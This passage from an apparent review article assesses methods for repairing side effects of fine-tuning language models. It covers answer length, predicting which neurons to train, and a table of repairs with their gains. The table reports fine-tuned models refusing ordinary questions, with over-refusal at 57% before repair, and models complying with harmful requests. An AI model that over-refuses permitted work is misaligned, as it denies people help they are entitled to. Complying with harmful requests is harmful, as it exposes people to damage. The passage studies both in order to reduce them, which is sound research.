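To test a diagnosis that answer length caused a trade-off, researchers would undo an internal change that fine-tuning caused and compare the result with retraining on answers of a different length. The steering experiments on length don't include that comparison.

Changing the training data is a hard baseline for these repairs to beat. In another of Becker and colleagues' methods, the base model drafts the training answers and a fact-checker removes unsupported claims, which shortens the answers. Asking the base model for longer drafts required no knowledge of the model's internal states, and it raised the number of correct claims in the fine-tuned model's biographies from 2,453 to 3,663 and the share of claims that were correct from 38% to 42%.

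Answer length is also relevant to recall-anchored distillation, since most of the sampled trivia errors were too long or badly formatted. The obvious data-based alternative is to remove the explanations from the medical training answers and retrain, but Chen and colleagues don't include this among their baselines.

### Predicting the mechanism before training

All these repairs start from damage that researchers have already seen. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) try to predict which components will matter after fine-tuning, so they can choose which ones to train. Looking for these components in the original model can give misleading results, because the model may not yet have a mechanism for the new task.

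They first make a tiny trial update, using 1% of the training data and 1% of the normal learning rate. Then they estimate how each component's patching effect would change if the weights kept moving in the same direction. If $E_a$ is the effect of component $a$, $S_a$ the slope of that effect with respect to the weights, and $\Delta\theta$ the trial update, the predicted effect is

$$E_a(\theta) + \tfrac12\big[S_a(\theta) + S_a(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta.$$

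The number $K$ sets how far to extrapolate. For a single weight, suppose the current effect is 1, the trial moves the weight by 0.01, and the slope is 50 now and 30 after a move ten times as large. With $K = 10$, the predicted effect is 1 + ½(50 + 30) × 10 × 0.01 = 5. Nobody knows the right distance in advance, so the method averages over ten values of $K$.

In one test, only the 20% of neurons with the highest predicted effects were trained. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy on arithmetic problems.

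| How they chose the neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All weights trained | 16% |
| At random | 44% |
| By effect in the original model | 56% |
| By effect after the trial update | 87% |
| By predicted effect | 99% |

Random choice is a suitable generic baseline, and the prediction clearly beats it. Most of the gain over the original model's ranking came from measuring effects after the trial update, though the extrapolation helped more on harder problems. The 16% for full fine-tuning is suspiciously low and may reflect poor training settings. In the test that instead set a LoRA rank for each component, random ranks already gave 76%, ranks based on effects after the trial update gave 99.6%, and ranks based on the full prediction gave 100%.

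Better learning of the target task doesn't show that the method predicts side effects. Average scores on general benchmarks were about 2 points higher with the method than with CircuitLoRA, the next-best one, but Chen, Zhu and Wang don't report these scores for randomly chosen components. Their tasks also have very short outputs, often a single token, so the method has not yet predicted a change in refusal, factual recall or answer length.

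### Which diagnoses have passed a test?

The table compares each repair with ordinary fine-tuning unless it says otherwise.

| Repair | Diagnosis | Gain | Cost to the intended task | Generic baseline tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Sharpness near the output | Harmful compliance 2% instead of 75% after 100 examples, 45% instead of 71% after 5,000 | Not measured | The method is itself generic |
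| ASAM | Sharpness near the output | Harmful compliance 63% instead of 75%, then 69% instead of 71% | Not measured | The method is itself generic |
| Penalty on refusal-direction drift, with warm-up | Drift of the refusal direction | Harmful compliance 20–38% instead of 61–71% | Almost none | Partly: safety examples alone, on one model |
| Trigger-matched prompts | Refusal triggers | Ordinary questions refused 21% instead of 57% with Alpaca | Harmful compliance 2–7 points higher | Yes: Alpaca and less similar prompts |
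| Self-distillation | Interference between facts | Known facts fall 2 points instead of 15 | Under 1.5 points fewer new facts | Yes: four limits on weight changes |
| Attention-only training | New facts enter through the MLPs | Known facts fall 1 point instead of 7 on Alpaca | Preferred rate 47% instead of 51% | Partly: training the MLPs only, on factual questions |
| Recall-anchored distillation | Facts present but not expressed | Trivia accuracy 0–8 points higher | At most 0.3 points | Yes: ordinary training on the same text |
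| Recall Rewrite | Training answers exceed the model's knowledge | 56% of claims correct instead of 36% | Half the biographies declined | Yes: the share of known claims varied, with refusals fixed |
| Training predicted neurons | Components that will matter later | Arithmetic 99% instead of 44% for random neurons | None seen | Yes: random neurons |

Two diagnoses are supported by results that a generic explanation probably would not predict. Training on harmless prompts reduced over-refusal much more when those prompts closely matched the harmful ones, and biographies were more accurate when the training answers contained only factual claims the model had already learned. Both diagnoses concern the training data. Among diagnoses of what happens inside the model, interference has the best support because self-distillation worked where limits on weight changes did not. However, other explanations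 also predict that result.

Drift of the refusal direction is a plausible cause, but it still has to be tested against the random-direction control. LoRA and ASAM succeed, but this could be because they reduce sharpness near the output or because they change the whole model less.
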